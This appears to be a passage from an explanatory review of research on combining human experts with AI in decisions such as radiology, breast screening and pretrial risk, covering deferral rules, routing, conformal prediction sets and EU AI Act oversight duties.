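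The result holds for any algorithm limited to the same nine inputs, but not for one with more. An AI that reads a patient's whole record might find the blood thinners there. The test also doesn't allow for the effect admission can have on what happens to a patient afterwards, although a separate specialist usually decided whether admitted patients needed urgent treatment. And the test can't show how to combine the doctors' knowledge with the score. Alur and colleagues describe passing it as a necessary condition for synergy.

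### Information that changes the decision

Extra information improves a decision only if it leads to a different action. In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) raise this objection to audits that look only for expert information. Suppose an AI estimates a 10% chance of disease, and a radiologist's reading raises it to 30%. If a missed disease and a false alarm are equally bad, the patient should be treated only above 50%, so the reading doesn't change the decision. If a missed disease is five times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to about 17%, and the reading leads to treatment.

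Shah and colleagues define the value of consulting a person on a case as the expected loss from keeping the AI's choice after learning the person's opinion. They estimated this value for 25 combinations of reader and condition, using five radiologists who had each read 500 chest X-rays for five conditions. The AI was a classifier built on DenseNet-121, a 2017 network design. On average, the radiologists' readings added a good deal of predictive information to the AI's predictions.

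The value of that information depended on how bad a missed disease was relative to a false alarm. When the two errors were equally bad, readers who added more information also added more value in all 25 combinations. When a missed disease was five times as bad as a false alarm, this relationship disappeared. When a false alarm was five times as bad as a missed disease, treatment required a probability of disease above five in six, and the readings had value in only seven combinations. Even in the tenth of cases where a reader disagreed most with the AI, about 97% of the readings did not change the best action.

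A second opinion that would be valuable in screening for a deadly cancer may therefore be worthless when the treatment is riskier than the disease. However, these figures are calculated from past readings. No radiologist in the study worked with the AI, so the figures describe what an ideal combination of reader and AI would gain.

### The benefit of advice minus the cost of misusing it

People are not ideal at combining information. In February 2026, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, separated what an AI's advice could contribute from what people lose by using it badly:

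benefit of AI advice = value of the AI's added information − penalty for misusing it

The benefit of the AI's information is how much it reduces the person's expected loss, where loss measures how bad a decision turns out to be. This benefit equals the value of the information minus a penalty. The value is how much the information would reduce the expected loss of an ideal reasoner who already knew everything the person knows. The penalty is the extra loss that arises because the person's decision differs from the ideal reasoner's. If the AI's information could cut the loss by 5 units but misuse adds 7, the person does 2 units worse with the AI than without it. The equation is exact for squared error and a family of related measures.

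How much a person can add depends on more than the AI's accuracy. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If either one flags a patient, that flag considered alone means a 6.5% chance of disease, probably too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the chance is 83.1%. By contrast, an accurate AI that examines the same X-ray as an expert and notices the same things adds almost nothing.

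The equation's baseline is a person who, working alone, makes perfect use of their own information. Real people make mistakes with the information they have, and the equation leaves out the benefit of advice that corrects those mistakes.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Amin and colleagues analyse a misuse called correlation neglect, in which people treat two judgments as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease before any evidence is considered, and a doctor and an AI each conclude that the probability is 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. If the two judgments rest on separate evidence, the odds multiply to 49 to 9, or about 84%. If both rest on the same shadow in the same X-ray, the second judgment adds nothing and the probability stays at 70%. A doctor who raises the estimate to 84% has counted the shadow twice, and would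 wrongly treat the patient if treatment made sense only above 80%.

Most real cases lie between these extremes. Amin and colleagues measure overlap as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. They model a person who ignores this overlap. The table applies their formulas to a person whose evidence is as informative as general background knowledge about such cases. The AI's strength is the precision of its evidence relative to the person's, where 1 means equally precise.

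| Overlap | Best arrangement as the AI gets stronger |
|---|---|
| 45% | Person with AI up to a strength of 1.55, then AI alone |
| 67% | Person alone up to 0.68, person with AI up to 1.10, then AI alone |
| 85% | Person alone up to 1, then AI alone |

Even a weak AI helps when it and the person have less than half of their evidence in common. When they share more than half, a weak AI does harm, because double-counting the shared evidence hurts more than the little new evidence helps. In this example, synergy is impossible when they share more than 75%, however strong the AI is.

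In all three rows, a sufficiently strong AI does best alone. This happens only because the person doesn't allow correctly for the overlap; someone who did would never do worse than the AI. The model also assumes that people don't learn from experience, and that a better AI draws more evidence from the same sources, so the overlap stays the same. A new kind of scan that only the AI analyses would reduce the overlap.

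### What 227 radiologists did with AI predictions

The best test of these ideas is an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, first published as a working paper in July 2023 and revised as *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They recruited 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's hospitals. The AI, a 2019 model called CheXpert, used only the X-ray. Radiologists always saw the X-ray, but the experiment varied whether they also saw the AI's predicted probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, including the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

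Of the radiologists, 159 assessed different patients under each of the four conditions. Another 33 assessed every patient under all four, with at least two weeks between readings to help them forget the earlier one. The remaining 35 assessed each patient first without the AI and then with it. For every possible finding, radiologists gave a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Since many chest conditions have no definitive test, the reference answer was the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists who saw the X-ray and the patient's history.

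The main analysis covers two broad findings, clouded areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a patient with the finding gets a higher predicted probability than a patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect accuracy scores 1. CheXpert scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of CheXpert's predictions and the radiologists' unaided estimates scored 0.88. The radiologists' estimates therefore contained some information that CheXpert's predictions lacked, but even an excellent way of combining the two would have been only slightly more accurate than CheXpert alone.

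Seeing the AI's predictions moved radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history did improve accuracy, reducing the average distance from the reference answer by 4%. The AI's helpful and harmful effects cancelled out, because radiologists improved when it was confident that a finding was absent but got worse when its prediction was in the uncertain middle range.

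Paying too little attention to the AI can't alone explain the losses, because someone who moves too little in the right direction still ends up better off. To look for another cause, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to their own evidence and to the AI's, using the 68 who had assessed the same patients with and without the AI. An ideal reasoner would give a weight of 1 to both their own evidence and whatever the AI added. The radiologists gave 0.88 to their own and 0.26 to the AI's. In the best-fitting model, they also treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had already seen in the X-ray.

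Together, these two mistakes can push an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist who has noticed a shadow puts the chance at 60%, and the AI puts it at 30%. If the radiologist treats the AI's 30% as independent evidence, it seems to support the diagnosis, because it is three times the usual rate. With the weights from the experiment, the radiologist would raise the estimate from 60% to 67%. But if the AI's 30% already took the same shadow into account, the radiologist should probably have lowered the estimate. In the data, radiologists also raised their estimates on average when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, whereas an ideal reasoner would have lowered them.

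This supports Amin and colleagues' account but doesn't independently confirm it, since they cite an earlier version of the experiment as motivation. It also shows that their model is incomplete, because the person in the model gives the AI's evidence full weight, while the radiologists gave it about a quarter of that.

Access to the clinical history is a less reliable reason to keep a person involved. CheXpert couldn't process a doctor's notes, but newer systems can, and o1 made its emergency-room diagnoses from written records. For each new system, we have to check again what a person knows that the AI doesn't.

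### Which radiologists gained

About 48% of the radiologists did better with CheXpert's predictions than without them. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu et al., 2024) examined 140 of the 227 radiologists and found that unaided performance did not consistently predict who would gain. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, first posted June 2026) used the data from all 227 and added a second trait, calibration.

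Martin converted the radiologists' probabilities into yes-or-no diagnoses for all 15 findings with AI predictions. The average accuracy of these diagnoses was 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it. To predict how much a radiologist would gain on one patient, Martin measured the radiologist's unaided accuracy and calibration on all their other patients. If that patient were included, one unusually bad reading would both lower the radiologist's measured ability and exaggerate the gain from the AI.

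Among radiologists with similar calibration, those with lower accuracy gained more, by 0.69 percentage points for each standard deviation. Among those with similar accuracy, better calibration was associated with an additional gain of 0.49 points per standard deviation. These differences are small, but about as large as the average gain of 0.52 points. Accuracy on its own was more weakly associated with the gain, and the association fell just short of statistical significance, which helps explain the earlier inconsistent results. An earlier experiment that Martin co-authored found the same pattern when members of the public judged whether people in photographs were over 21.

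The accuracy result is firmer than the calibration result. The calibration result narrowly loses statistical significance when every radiologist is given equal weight, and clearly loses it under another common measure of calibration, though the estimate stays positive in both cases. Martin's measure is also a crude guide to whether people know when they are right, because it compares only their average confidence with their average accuracy. And the association doesn't show that training people to be better calibrated would help them use an AI.

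### Reasons for a human role other than accuracy

Before anyone can measure accuracy, somebody has to decide what counts as a good result. In the study of gut bleeding, Alur and colleagues counted an admission as right if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as wrong if the patient was back in hospital within 30 days. A hospital with few free beds, or one whose patients live far away, might reasonably choose a different goal.

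People also have to weigh one kind of error against another. The most accurate rule in that study was to admit only patients who scored above 7. It was right for 79% of patients, compared with 55% for the doctors, but it would have sent home 27% of those who needed care. The doctors sent home only about 1% of those patients, but they admitted 86% of all patients when about 42% needed it. Which is better depends on how bad an unnecessary night in hospital is compared with a missed bleed, which accuracy does not measure. Alur and colleagues caution that there are often reasons of principle to prefer human decision-makers, and that failing their test would not be a recommendation to automate.

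Neither reason requires a person to review every case. A hospital can choose its goal and threshold once and let an algorithm apply them. A person is needed in individual cases when patients' values differ, for example because someone would rather accept a slightly higher risk than spend a night away from a dependent child.

Another reason is that somebody should answer for the result. If a hospital wrongly sends a patient home, the patient can demand an explanation from a doctor, and a court or professional body can hold the doctor responsible. But it would be unfair to blame a doctor who had neither the time to check the AI's answer nor the authority to change it.

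Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is meant to secure those conditions. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

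Article 14 does not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Under the amended *Article 113*, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring. They apply to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the amendment left the human-oversight duties for the listed uses unchanged. Those duties give the overseer the power to override the AI, but they don't require anyone to show that overrides correct more errors than they cause.

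## Does it help to give some cases to people and others to the AI?

When a person reviews every answer an AI gives, their main job is to find the AI's errors, which people are often bad at. Routing whole cases avoids this because the person decides only the cases that a rule assigns to them. If the rule can predict who is more likely to be right, the two together will do better than either deciding every case. The strongest evidence for routing comes from a Swedish breast-screening trial, in which radiologists with an AI found more cancers with 44% fewer readings. Much of the other evidence comes from past or simulated answers, not from people working under such a rule.

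### From a confidence threshold to a deferral rule

The simplest rule is to let the AI decide a case if its confidence reaches a set threshold and otherwise pass it to a person. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) uses this rule as a baseline, with an image classifier that labels every picture it is at least 50% confident about and sends each of the others to a randomly chosen human expert.

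A confidence threshold is easy to set up because it needs no data about people, but it doesn't account for whether the person would do any better than the AI. A blurred photograph may be as hard for a person as for the AI, in which case handing it over only adds time. One 2026 study of diverse tasks found that routing by confidence gave a gain of just 0.4 points.

A deferral rule compares the two. It passes a case to the person if

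the person's chance of being right − c > the AI's chance of being right

Here c is the penalty for using the person's time, measured in wrong answers. If c is 0.05, consulting a person 20 times is as bad as making one error. When some errors are worse than others, the rule compares expected losses instead of chances of being right.

Suppose c is 0.05 and a hospital has two kinds of scan.

| | Scan A | Scan B |
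|---|---|---|
| AI's chance of being right | 70% | 55% |
| Radiologist's chance of being right | 95% | 50% |
| Radiologist's chance, less the cost | 90% | 45% |
| Who decides under a 60% confidence threshold | AI | Radiologist |
| Who decides under the deferral rule | Radiologist | AI |

With 100 scans of each kind, the threshold gives 70 + 50 = 120 right answers and the deferral rule gives 95 + 55 = 150. Both rules send 100 scans to the radiologist, but the threshold does worse because it sends the ones where a radiologist can't help.

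A deferral rule can also choose between people. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, the three experts were groups of people who had labelled photographs. The researchers added errors to the labels so that each group was reliable only on certain categories, such as frogs, horses, ships and trucks. With a penalty of 0.05 for consulting any group, the groups chosen by the learned rule were right substantially more often than those the baseline picked at random.

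### Training the AI and the rule together

A hospital doesn't know the percentages in the table in advance, so a system has to estimate them. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel did this in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), an early paper on "learning to defer", in which a single training process shapes both the AI's answers and the rule for passing cases to a person. Training them together matters because a model of limited size can't be good at everything. Suppose a radiologist reliably recognises cysts but often misses tiny specks of calcium. If training counts only the errors of whoever handles each scan, making the model better at cysts won't lower the error count, so the model improves on the specks instead, and the rule learns to give it those scans.

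In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag gave the model one extra possible answer, "defer". The model divides a total score of 1 among all the answers, including "defer". Training penalises the model for giving the correct answer a low score and, in cases that the person got right, also for giving "defer" a low score.

Let p be the probability that a particular answer is correct and h the probability that the person is right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the scores settle at

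- p/(1 + h) for each ordinary answer
- h/(1 + h) for "defer"

"Defer" therefore gets the highest score exactly when the person is more likely to be right than the AI's best answer. This is the deferral rule with no penalty for deferring. For example, if the chance of cancer is 60% and the radiologist would be right 80% of the time, "defer" scores 0.44, "cancer" 0.33 and "no cancer" 0.22, so the scan goes to the radiologist.

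This training requires cases with both the correct answer and the answer the person gave without help. Many workplaces don't have such records. A bank can't learn whether an applicant would have repaid a loan it refused, and when a doctor has seen the AI's suggestion, there is no record of what the doctor would have answered alone. The records also describe particular people, so a rule trained on one radiologist's errors may send the wrong scans to a new colleague.

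Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen (2026), in *L2CU*, describe two existing ways to defer to someone new. One feeds the system a small sample of the newcomer's decisions and adjusts the rule to fit them. The other starts from a general statistical model of how experts behave. Their own method handles new people too, but it combines the two answers instead of deferring:

1. It groups past users by their typical mistakes. One group might often label horses as deer.
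2. It trains a separate model for each group, which takes both the picture and the user's label and gives the final answer.
3. A new user labels a small set of pictures with known answers, and the system matches the user to a group.
4. The system turns away any user whom its image classifier doesn't outperform on those pictures.

In a test on everyday photographs, the method raised the average accuracy of 80 simulated new users from 83.6% to 98.9%. When Pitawela and colleagues put all users in one group, average accuracy was only 91.8% and 11 of the 80 did not improve, so knowing a person's typical errors helped. But the classifier alone was right on about 99% of the photographs in their breakdown of the answers, so most of the users' gain came from the AI. Nobody worked with the system in this test. The researchers generated the users' labels from each person's past error rates for each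 category, so a simulated user was as likely to mislabel a clear picture of a horse as an unclear one.

### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested routing on real patients. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to one of two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. For half of the women, two radiologists read each scan without AI, which is the European standard. For the other half, a commercial system called Transpara (version 1.7.0) scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total.

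Radiologists saw the AI's score from the start (AI-first). For scans scoring 8 or more, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists saw these marks only after finishing a first look (AI-follow). Hernström and colleagues showed the scores because they hoped radiologists would raise fewer false alarms on low-scoring scans and miss fewer cancers on high-scoring ones. Radiologists could send a difficult case to a meeting of two colleagues, and people always made the final decision to recall a woman.

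Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The table combines these results with the earlier ones and with the case counts in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

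| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

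Sensitivity is the share of all cancers that screening found. With AI, it was 338 out of 420 (338 + 82), or 80.5%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists did not recall. The AI-supported group needed 44% fewer readings, but this figure doesn't account for how long each reading took.

The trial was designed to test non-inferiority, meaning that the new method was not worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen beforehand. The margin was 20%, so the rate of interval cancers with AI support could be at most 1.2 times the standard rate. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The top of that interval is just below 1.2, so the method passed narrowly. The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers, even though there were 11 fewer with it. Non-inferiority is a sensible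 test here because a method that nearly halves the number of readings is worth having even if it is only about as safe.

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, and it held for invasive cancers and across ages and breast densities. How much the women benefited is less clear, because screening finds some cancers that would never have caused harm, and finding more of those raises sensitivity without helping anyone. Of the 76 extra cancers, most were small invasive ones and 23 were "in situ", meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. About half of the extra in situ cancers were of the most aggressive grade. Hernström and colleagues consider most of the extra detections clinically useful but acknowledge that some of the others may be overdiagnosis.

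Every scan that the AI scored still went to at least one radiologist. The trial compared two workflows, and radiologists with the AI found more cancers than radiologists without it. That shows augmentation, but the trial can't test for synergy because no group of women had their scans read by the AI alone. Recalling everyone who scored 10 would have meant 3,800 recalls instead of 1,110. An AI working alone could use a higher cut-off, but we can't tell from the trial how many cancers it would then miss. Radiologists filtered the AI's warnings. Their instructions were to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, and they recalled only 38.9% of those women.

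The trial also introduced the routing, the visible scores and the marks together, so it can't measure their separate effects. Routing only removed second readers, which is unlikely to have uncovered extra cancers. Most likely, routing reduced the workload, while the scores and marks helped the remaining radiologists find more cancers.

### People who delegate and AIs that delegate

Either the person or the AI can decide which cases to hand to the other, instead of following a fixed rule. *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) compared the two directions in experiments where people and an AI classified the same kinds of item. The AI was more accurate than the people. The pair did better than the AI alone (synergy) when the AI delegated cases to people, but not when people delegated cases to the AI. The experiments date from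 2019 or earlier, so the AI was much weaker than current systems.

Fügener and colleagues attribute the difference to people's poor knowledge of their own limits. To delegate well, people have to recognise the cases they are likely to get wrong. Someone who confidently mistakes one breed of dog for another will keep photographs that should go to the AI. The researchers distinguish this from reluctance to use an AI, because people don't realise they lack this knowledge. Encouraging them to trust the AI more wouldn't solve the problem, since they still wouldn't know which cases to give it.

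Working with people improved the AI's results even when those people performed poorly. As with overrides, the benefit depends on whether the person is right in the cases the AI gets wrong.

Recent language models can also choose when to involve a person without special training. In October 2026, Li, Liu and colleagues put a model and a person in the same small maze, each controlling one figure (*Who Takes the Lead?*). The pair had to get either figure to the exit in as few turns as possible, and only one figure could move per turn. Each turn, the model could move its own figure or give the turn to the person, with or without a suggested direction. The model received the full map, while the person saw only the area around their own figure.

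Li and colleagues varied who started closer to the exit. The shorter route always took five moves, and in the unequal mazes the longer one took seven. They first tested each model alone. GPT-5.6 Sol, Command A+ and Qwen 3.8 27B finished at least 98% of the mazes, while Command R, a model from 2024, finished 22%. The next table shows how often each model let the person go first, over 40 games per cell.

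| Model | AI closer | Equal distance | Person closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Command R | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

The three strong models involved the person mostly when the person had something to offer, while Command R did so fairly often regardless of where the figures stood. Command R was the worst at telling when the person could help, though it would seem the most collaborative if we looked only at how often each model involved the person across all three conditions. Whenever a model gave the person the first turn, it also suggested a direction, so the models used the person's position without leaving the choice of route entirely to them.

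Deciding when to hand a task to the person is much easier in the maze than in a hospital, because a model with the map can count the steps on both routes, but nobody can tell from a scan how likely a radiologist is to make an error. The person's only advantage in the maze was where their figure stood, not anything they knew. The four human players also wrote the paper, so we don't know how other people would respond to the models' suggestions. Involving the person did not always lead to success, either. Teams with Command A+ finished every maze when the distances were equal, but only 87.5% when the person was closer.

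### Advice only when it is likely to help

Routing can also determine when the AI gives advice, while the person still makes every decision. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested this with 1,096 online participants. Participants estimated how likely each of 50 real defendants from past American cases was to break the terms of their pretrial release. After each answer, the system decided whether to show an algorithm's estimate, which the participant could use to revise the answer.

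The system learned when to show the algorithm's advice from 6,250 predictions that 250 people had made in an earlier experiment. Its training data included whether the algorithm had been closer to the truth than the person on each prediction. In the new experiment, it gave advice on 37.0% of the predictions, close to the 37.5% on which the algorithm was more accurate. Its decision whether to give advice was correct 74% of the time.

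Noti and Chen compared this with four other arrangements. One of them, perfectly timed advice, was possible only because the researchers already knew what each defendant had done. The score in the table is 1 minus the squared error, averaged over all predictions, so higher is better.

| Arrangement | Score | How often people adopted the advice exactly |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.719 | – |
| Advice at random times | 0.755 | 68.3% |
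| Advice every time | 0.770 | 30.5% |
| Advice when the system expected it to help | 0.781 | 73.5% |
| Perfectly timed advice | 0.825 | 72.3% |
| Algorithm alone | about 0.80 | – |

Selective advice led to better estimates than constant advice, a statistically significant difference. People also paid more attention to advice when it was rarer. Even when its timing was random, they adopted it more than twice as often as when it appeared every time, and within the random group, participants who happened to receive less advice were more likely to follow it. Constant advice also led people to imitate the algorithm. It never predicted a risk of zero, and participants who always saw its estimates almost stopped predicting zero too, even though people's predictions of zero were more accurate than their average prediction.

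People with selective advice still scored lower than the algorithm alone on this measure, so the result is augmentation without synergy. On a second measure, which subtracts the absolute error instead of the squared error, they did slightly better than the algorithm (0.622 against about 0.60). That comparison means little, because this measure rewards extreme guesses. Only about a third of the defendants broke their terms, so predicting zero risk for everyone would have scored about 0.67, higher than any group in the experiment.

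Selective advice also changed the type of error. People wrongly rated as high-risk 23% of the defendants who kept their terms, compared with 38% under constant advice. But they missed 51% of those who broke their terms, compared with 42%. A court concerned mainly about new crimes might therefore prefer constant advice, despite its lower score.

### Choosing between the AI, the radiologist and both

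In *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (November 2026), Gao, Pang and colleagues considered together who should decide a case and what the system should show the person. They start from the idea that a person's answer depends on what the system displays. They cite Bondi and colleagues (2022), who found that people can do better when they learn that the AI has deferred a case but don't see its prediction. A deferral rule that uses one fixed estimate of the person's chance of being right can't represent this, because that chance changes with the display.

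Their system therefore predicts the result of every available arrangement for a case and picks the one with the lowest total loss:

total loss = error of the final answer + c, if the system consults a person

If radiologists become scarcer, the hospital can raise c and get a new rule from the same predictions without retraining the system. This is useful because radiologists have less time to spare in a crowded emergency department than on a quiet afternoon.

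Gao and colleagues tested the system on data from 159 of the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment. For each X-ray, the system could use the AI alone, the radiologist alone, or the radiologist with the AI. It trained on 259 X-rays and then chose among these options for another 65. A prediction's score is 1 minus its distance from the right answer, so a radiologist who gives a 70% probability to a condition that is present scores 0.7. With a penalty of 0.02 for consulting a radiologist, doing so is worthwhile only if it brings the probability at least two percentage points closer to the right answer.

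The comparison in the table is the single arrangement that had done best in training at that cost, applied to every X-ray.

| Cost | Finding | X-rays with a radiologist | Score less cost, system | Score less cost, single arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clouded areas in the lungs | 93.8% | 0.795 | 0.771 (radiologist with AI) |
| 0 | Heart and central chest | 78.5% | 0.768 | 0.743 (radiologist with AI) |
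| 0.02 | Clouded areas in the lungs | 53.8% | 0.763 | 0.751 (radiologist with AI) |
| 0.02 | Heart and central chest | 1.5% | 0.767 | 0.723 (radiologist with AI) |
| 0.05 | Clouded areas in the lungs | 7.7% | 0.716 | 0.697 (AI alone) |
| 0.05 | Heart and central chest | 0% | 0.768 | 0.768 (AI alone) |

When consulting radiologists had a cost of 0.10 or more, the system used the AI alone for every X-ray. How much the radiologists helped depended heavily on the finding. For clouded lungs, the AI alone scored 0.697, and choosing case by case raised the score by almost 0.1 when consulting radiologists had no cost. For the heart and central chest, the AI alone scored 0.768, and consulting radiologists on more than three-quarters of the X-rays left the score unchanged.

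A far simpler rule would have given much of the benefit by using a radiologist with the AI for lungs and the AI alone for hearts. At a cost of 0.02, this rule would have averaged 0.760 across the two findings, compared with 0.765 for the system and 0.737 for the single arrangement. The simple rule benefits from hindsight because it comes from the test results. Still, a hospital might get most of the gain by checking which tasks its radiologists improve, before it tries to predict this for each patient. No radiologist worked under the system's rule, and the test used only 65 X-rays, so small differences in these scores could be chance.

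The same study also used house price estimates from 437 people. The system already had each person's first estimate. It could keep that estimate, use either of two AI predictions, or pay for the person to revise the estimate with an AI's help. The best single choice, using one of the AIs for every house, had an average error of 13.4%. Choosing case by case reduced the error to 10.5% when revisions were free, though the system asked for one in fewer than 3% of cases. When revisions were expensive, it asked for none and the error was 10.6%, so almost all of the gain came from choosing among existing answers. The gain may be smaller for new houses, because the system was tested on new people but probably on many of the same houses it had trained on.

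## Does it help to split a single decision into parts?

Routing gives each whole case to either the person or the AI, but the two can also divide the work within a case. The AI can narrow the options and leave the choice to the person, pick out the facts the person should look at, or ask the person for a missing piece and work out the answer itself. Only three experiments in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues assigned subtasks in advance, so the evidence comes from other studies. The best results come from short lists of options. In image labelling and a firefighting game, people who had to choose from such a list did better than either people alone or the AI alone. Breaking questions into subtasks has worked for some kinds of question and failed badly for others.

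### Choosing from a short list

A short list helps only if it usually contains the right answer. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for building lists, called prediction sets, that contain the right answer at a rate the designer chooses. The method works with any AI that scores each possible answer, and it needs some past cases with known answers.

Suppose a designer wants lists of bird species that contain the right one 80% of the time, and has nine photographs of known birds.

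1. The AI scores every species for each photograph. Its scores for the right species, from highest to lowest, are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10.
2. The designer takes the eighth-highest of these, 0.30, as the cut-off.
3. For each new photograph, the list contains every species that scores at least 0.30.

If a new photograph scores 0.92 for sparrow, the list contains only "sparrow". If it scores 0.48 for finch, 0.36 for sparrow and 0.16 for wren, the list contains "finch" and "sparrow". So a longer list means the AI is less sure.

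The 80% comes from counting ranks. If a new photograph is of the same kind as the other nine, the score for its correct species is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth. It meets the cut-off if it ranks in the top eight. In general, with n past cases and an acceptable error rate α, the cut-off is the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

The rate is an average over all photographs. If half the photographs are easy and their lists always contain the right species, the lists for the difficult half might contain it only 60% of the time, and a person looking at a difficult photograph wouldn't know that its list was less reliable. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) question more generally how such guarantees relate to decision makers' goals and strategies.

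When people have to choose from the list,

joint accuracy = share of lists that contain the right answer × share of those lists from which the person picks it

A longer list is more likely to contain the right answer, but it also makes the right answer harder to pick. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, studied this trade-off with 2,751 people who sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories. The AI, a 2015 network design called VGG-19, was right 84.8% of the time, and people without help were right 76.0% of the time. If the lists contained the right category 95% of the time, people would have to pick it from 89% of those lists to match the AI. Some lists may contain only the right category, which makes 89% easier to reach because people can't choose wrongly from them.

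The best list length depends on how people choose, so a designer has to test different lengths on people. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez reduced the number of tests by assuming that someone who finds the right category in a long list would also find it in a shorter list that still contains it. Each answer then provides information about many other lists.

They also tested whether people should be allowed to choose a category outside the list. Some participants had to choose from the list, while others could select "Other" and name a different category. The first group was more accurate across the whole range of competitive cut-offs. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) explains that participants who could select "Other" got the answer wrong when the right category was on the list more often than they found the right category when it was missing.

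Removing an option therefore improved accuracy, but these participants probably had no information about the photographs that the AI lacked. A doctor who has just learned that a patient takes blood thinners does have such information, but couldn't use it to choose the right treatment if the system had ruled that treatment out.

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, let everyone choose any answer and tested which kind of list is more useful by randomly assigning people to get no help, a list of the AI's top three answers, or a conformal list. The three tasks were naming objects photographed from awkward angles, identifying the emotion in a Reddit comment, and deciding what kind of thing a name in a sentence refers to. The AI systems were CLIP, an image model from 2021, and two models based on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019.

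People with conformal lists were more accurate than people with top-three lists on all three tasks. Cresswell and colleagues had set the two kinds of list to contain the right answer about equally often, so they attribute the difference to what people can learn about the AI's uncertainty from a list's length. However, the conformal lists were also shorter, averaging between 1.7 and 2.5 answers, which could have made choosing easier even for people who ignored the length. Participants also had 20 practice examples and saw the right answer after each decision. People may need both the practice and the feedback to learn what a long list means.

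### Narrowing the choices at every step

Many tasks involve a series of choices, each of which affects the next. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a game in which they tried to save as many tiles as possible from a forest fire on a grid of 100. At each step, the player put out the fire on one burning tile, while fire could spread from the others to neighbouring tiles. A burning tile that the player left alone burned out after three steps.

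The AI was a Deep Q-Network, a 2015 design that learns to estimate how good each action is in the long run. Straitouri and colleagues rescaled its estimates at every step so that the best action scored 1 and the worst scored 0. Players could choose only tiles whose score, after a small random boost, was within ε of the best. The player can choose any burning tile when ε is 1, but the AI in effect makes the choice when ε is 0.

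Players did best when ε was about 0.1, with an average result 29.65% better than that of people playing without help and 2.31% better than the AI's. The advantage over the AI is small but statistically significant, so this is a case of synergy even though the AI was much better than the people it worked with. Players didn't have to judge when to trust the AI, since the system had already removed the actions it rated as poor.

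The comparison somewhat favours the system, because Straitouri and colleagues tried many values of ε and reported the best. The range included leaving everything to the AI and leaving everything to the person, so with enough data the best value can't do worse than either. They also call the game a "toy". A hospital would need many patients to find its own best value.

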